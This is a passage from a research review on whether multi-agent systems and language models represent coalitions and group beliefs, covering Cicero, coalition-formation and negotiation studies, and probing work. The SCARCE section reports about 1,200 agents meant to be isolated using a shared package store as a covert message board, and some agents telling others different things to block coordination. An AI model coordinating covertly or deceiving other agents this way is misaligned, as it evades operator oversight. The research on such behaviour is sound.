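A network that learns from experience may have no such variable. Albrecht and Stone use the term implicit modelling for systems that encode something about other agents without making explicit predictions about them. For example, a network can take features of an opponent as input and directly estimate the value of each of its own actions.

Another approach is to replace a crowd by its average. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yaodong Yang and colleagues have each agent j estimate the value of an action as

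Q_j(s, a_j, ā_j),

where s is the situation, a_j is the agent's own action and ā_j is the average action of its neighbours. For a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, the 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices of 100 other drivers become one number, the share who take the bridge. But the average hides coalitions. If half the drivers take the bridge, they may be 50 strangers, some of whom will switch to the tunnel when traffic builds up, or 50 strikers who have agreed to block it.

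Edward Hughes and colleagues (2020) studied whether agents learn to form alliances in games where one player's gain is always another's loss. With three or more players, two can profit by joining forces against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other. Agents that learned from their own rewards failed to form alliances until they could make binding contracts. Since a binding contract makes a partner predictable, an agent could benefit from the contract without representing the alliance.

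Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Meta's program Cicero (2022) played 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice the human average. Cicero first predicted each player's moves separately, using its own conversation with that player. To allow for plans the others might have made in conversations it couldn't see, it then sampled combinations of moves and gave more weight to combinations whose moves tend to occur together. Cicero could therefore expect France and Germany to attack together without a variable for their alliance's goals.

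Since 2025, much of the work has used language models. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) mentions a program by Kulkarni and colleagues that detects existing coalitions from what Diplomacy players write. Some newer theory still treats players individually. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that uses a separate model for each of the other players to estimate how many steps ahead they reason. The paper reports no experiments.

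### Coalitions among language-model agents

Language-model agents sometimes organise themselves in ways nobody planned. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

To study such behaviour under controlled conditions, Kumar and colleagues gave five coding agents a program each to rebuild but only one machine to run code on. The agents had to negotiate for turns. They bid credits, could exchange private messages, and then voted on the order. Three language models classified the negotiations for each of the eight models tested. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the classifiers found each behaviour.

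| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Four older or smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a coalition | 27 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Giving up a better option out of loyalty to it | 6 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Favouring a partner over an equally deserving agent | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Unlike Hughes and colleagues' agents, these agents made lasting agreements without any means of enforcing them. But when GLM-5.3 agents couldn't remember earlier rounds, their coalition formation rate fell from 27% to zero.

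SCARCE therefore tests how groups form and behave, but not whether any agent represents a group as a unit. An agent can keep a promise to take turns with a partner by remembering one fact about that partner. A better test would check whether a third agent that knows about the arrangement expects one partner to defend the other's turn, as it should if it sees the two as a bloc. The closest behaviour to this that Kumar and colleagues recorded was divide-and-conquer, in which an agent tells two others different things to stop them from coordinating. They found it in under 1% of GLM-5.2's rounds and in no other model.

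Guo and colleagues studied which groups agents choose to join. They used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all models from 2024. In most of the 2,400 episodes, the agents took turns saying whether they would rather be in another group, and a grouping counted as stable once no agent wanted to move. When the instructions told agents to compare the groups' skills and how hard it would be to coordinate, 73.2% of episodes ended in a stable grouping. The figure was 58.4% when the agents were told only to reason step by step, and 41.8% when they stated their preferences directly.

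These percentages don't show that the agents understood the groups. Guo and colleagues define the value of a group of k agents as

(average of the group's best score on each of three skills) − 0.15 × k^1.3,

shared equally. By this formula, each of the six agents gets at least 0.51 alone, no pair gives its members more than about 0.20 each, and larger groups give even less. Agents that worked this out would all have stayed alone. The percentages instead measure how often the agents' stated preferences settled down. The experiment tests judgments about groups, but these groups have no beliefs or goals for an agent to represent.

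### Questions about a partner's mind

In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly about the minds of the agents they negotiated with. They ran 160 negotiations between pairs of agents over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same thing. Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one factor at a time.

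The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-optimal. In 76.6% of deals, they missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. On both measures, they did no better than picking at random among the deals acceptable to both sides.

The model correctly named its partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Li and colleagues also gave the same transcripts to a reader that had not taken part, and varied only that reader's table. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its table was inverted. It was partly assuming that the partner shared its priorities.

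Agents were better at saying what their partners believed about them, matching the partner's own report 72.5% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they follow what their partner is thinking. However, the same model answered for both sides after reading the same transcript, so some of this agreement may arise because one model tends to give similar answers about the same text.

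The study tests models of individuals, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to larger groups. But their method would work well for coalitions. Researchers could keep Ana, Ben and Carla's statements the same and change only whether the three belong to a union that votes together. If the model's prediction of the contract they will get never changes, it isn't using their union membership.

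*Beneath the Surface* (2026) comes closer to testing a group's belief. In a storytelling game, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro received the same background information, which the other players lacked. When the researchers told the models that they had the same information, they scored well and showed that they were aware of sharing it. When they weren't told, neither showed much sign of working this out, even though each could remember the last three rounds. In that case, the models believed the same thing without reaching a common belief. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

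*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to represent its partner internally instead of describing it in words. During training, the partner is a copy of the same model and reasons in writing before it acts. The method records the partner's activations at ten points in this reasoning. The agent can't see the reasoning, but it learns to produce ten similar vectors from what it can see. It then uses these vectors when choosing its own action.

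In a cooperative cooking game, this training raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. The agent also got better at questions about its partner, with six options for each:

| Question about the partner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| What does it believe the agent is trying to do? | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Which job is it doing? | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| What will it do next? | 55.3% | 64.0% |

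Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested the method in negotiations among six parties, where it raised the share of successful deals from 62% to 71%. The vectors still represent one partner's reasoning, so this is also a study of individuals. To extend it to groups, researchers could compare an agent that has one set of vectors for a whole bloc with one that has a set for each member.

### Reading beliefs and groups from activations

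Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while the models processed stories in which a character has a false belief. The probes recovered both what the character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in a video model shown scenes from a simple grid world. Both studies concern the beliefs of individuals.

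In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for groups of agents by measuring how much one agent's activations reveal about another's, then dividing the agents where these connections are weakest. They trained twelve small networks in three groups of four, and rewarded members of a group for choosing the same action. In four of five runs, the first division did not split any group. When two agents swapped groups, the method found the new groups in all five runs.

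Members of a group also received the same signal as part of their input, which could explain much of this result. In a control experiment, Berg and colleagues trained another twelve networks separately, so that members of a group gave the same answers without ever interacting. The method found no groups when each network received different inputs, but clear ones when all received the same inputs.

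Berg and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it read about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. This is closer to the manager's position, because the model doesn't belong to the groups it reads about. When the text described two teams, the activations at the four names divided into those teams in all five runs. When it described one big team, the same division appeared in only one run. When the text said that Alice and Bob were a team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the activations still divided by the stated teams.

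The method shows which agents belong together, but not what a team wants or believes. Its coalitions are sets of agents with related activations, whereas those in Ngo's coalitional agency have beliefs and values of their own. Teammates' names may have had related activations because the names appeared next to each other, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob". Berg and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so we can't tell whether the model uses the grouping when it answers questions.

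### Changing what a network represents

Several studies of individual beliefs have taken that further step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2024 probing study also changed the activations its probes read, which altered the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) altered the activations of Gemma-3-4B, which raised its accuracy on 1,000 stories about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activity related to perceiving emotions also rose, and activity related to questioning fell. They conclude that theory of mind in language models depends on emotional processing. But the alteration could have raised both accuracy and emotional activity without either causing the other.

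*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows in more detail how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. The models are given sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. Steele and colleagues copy a small part of the activations from one run into another and see how the answer changes.

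They found that one part of the activations, the "slot", holds a colour, and another, the "router", selects which view to report. Changing the slot changes the answer about reality roughly as easily as the answer about Anna's belief, so the slot doesn't mark whose view the colour belongs to. Changing the router switched the answer between the real colour and the one in Anna's belief, in either direction, in every case. Removing the belief router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

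The study also shows why reading a variable with a probe is weaker evidence than altering it. In one model, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished colours that were beliefs from colours that were facts, but altering the slot at that word didn't switch the model between belief and fact.

None of these probing and intervention studies looks for a variable that represents a group's goal or belief. A similar experiment could do so using stories in which a union demands better pay while two of its members want better hours. If the network has a separate router for the union's view, altering it should change the answer about the union but not the answers about Ana, Ben and Carla. If the network instead works out the union's view from its members' wishes, altering its representation of Ben's wishes should also change the answer about the union.

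### Talking about a coalition and acting on a model of one

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about unions, alliances and cartels. A model can explain why a union might reject an offer and still not use that explanation when it makes the union an offer. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to say what others think, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act accordingly, and reports that models with the first don't always have the second.

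Li and colleagues acknowledge that what a model says about its partner may differ from what guided its moves. They split the negotiations by how accurate the models' answers about their partners were. In the more accurate half, 26.7% of deals had the best outcome on the issue where both sides agreed, against 18.8% in the rest. But that half wasted almost as much of the available value (20.0% against 21.3%). Sivakumaran and colleagues found that putting a partner's reasoning into words helped only a little. Agents they trained to do this averaged 97.6 in the cooking game, against 106.7 for those that used the vectors.

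The coalition rates in SCARCE depend partly on how agents talk, because SCARCE counts an explicit statement about future cooperation as forming a coalition. The loyalty figures are better evidence, because a loyal agent gives up something it could have had. An agent could also use a model of a group without ever mentioning it, and the coalition rates would miss this.

Researchers could test for the gap by comparing the probabilities that a system states with those implied by its choices. Suppose the firm's AI system says that a secret deal with Ben has a 90% chance of provoking a strike. If the deal works, it saves the firm 2, and a strike costs the firm 12. By the system's own estimate, the deal is worth

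0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−12) = −10.6.

If the system is trying to save the firm money and offers Ben the deal, it is acting as if the chance of a strike were below 1/7. Researchers could vary the saving from the deal and the cost of a strike to find the point at which the system stops making the offer. They could then repeat the test with Ana, Ben and Carla as unconnected workers who want the same things as before. A system that uses a model of the union should stop at a much lower strike cost, for the same saving, when the three belong to a union.
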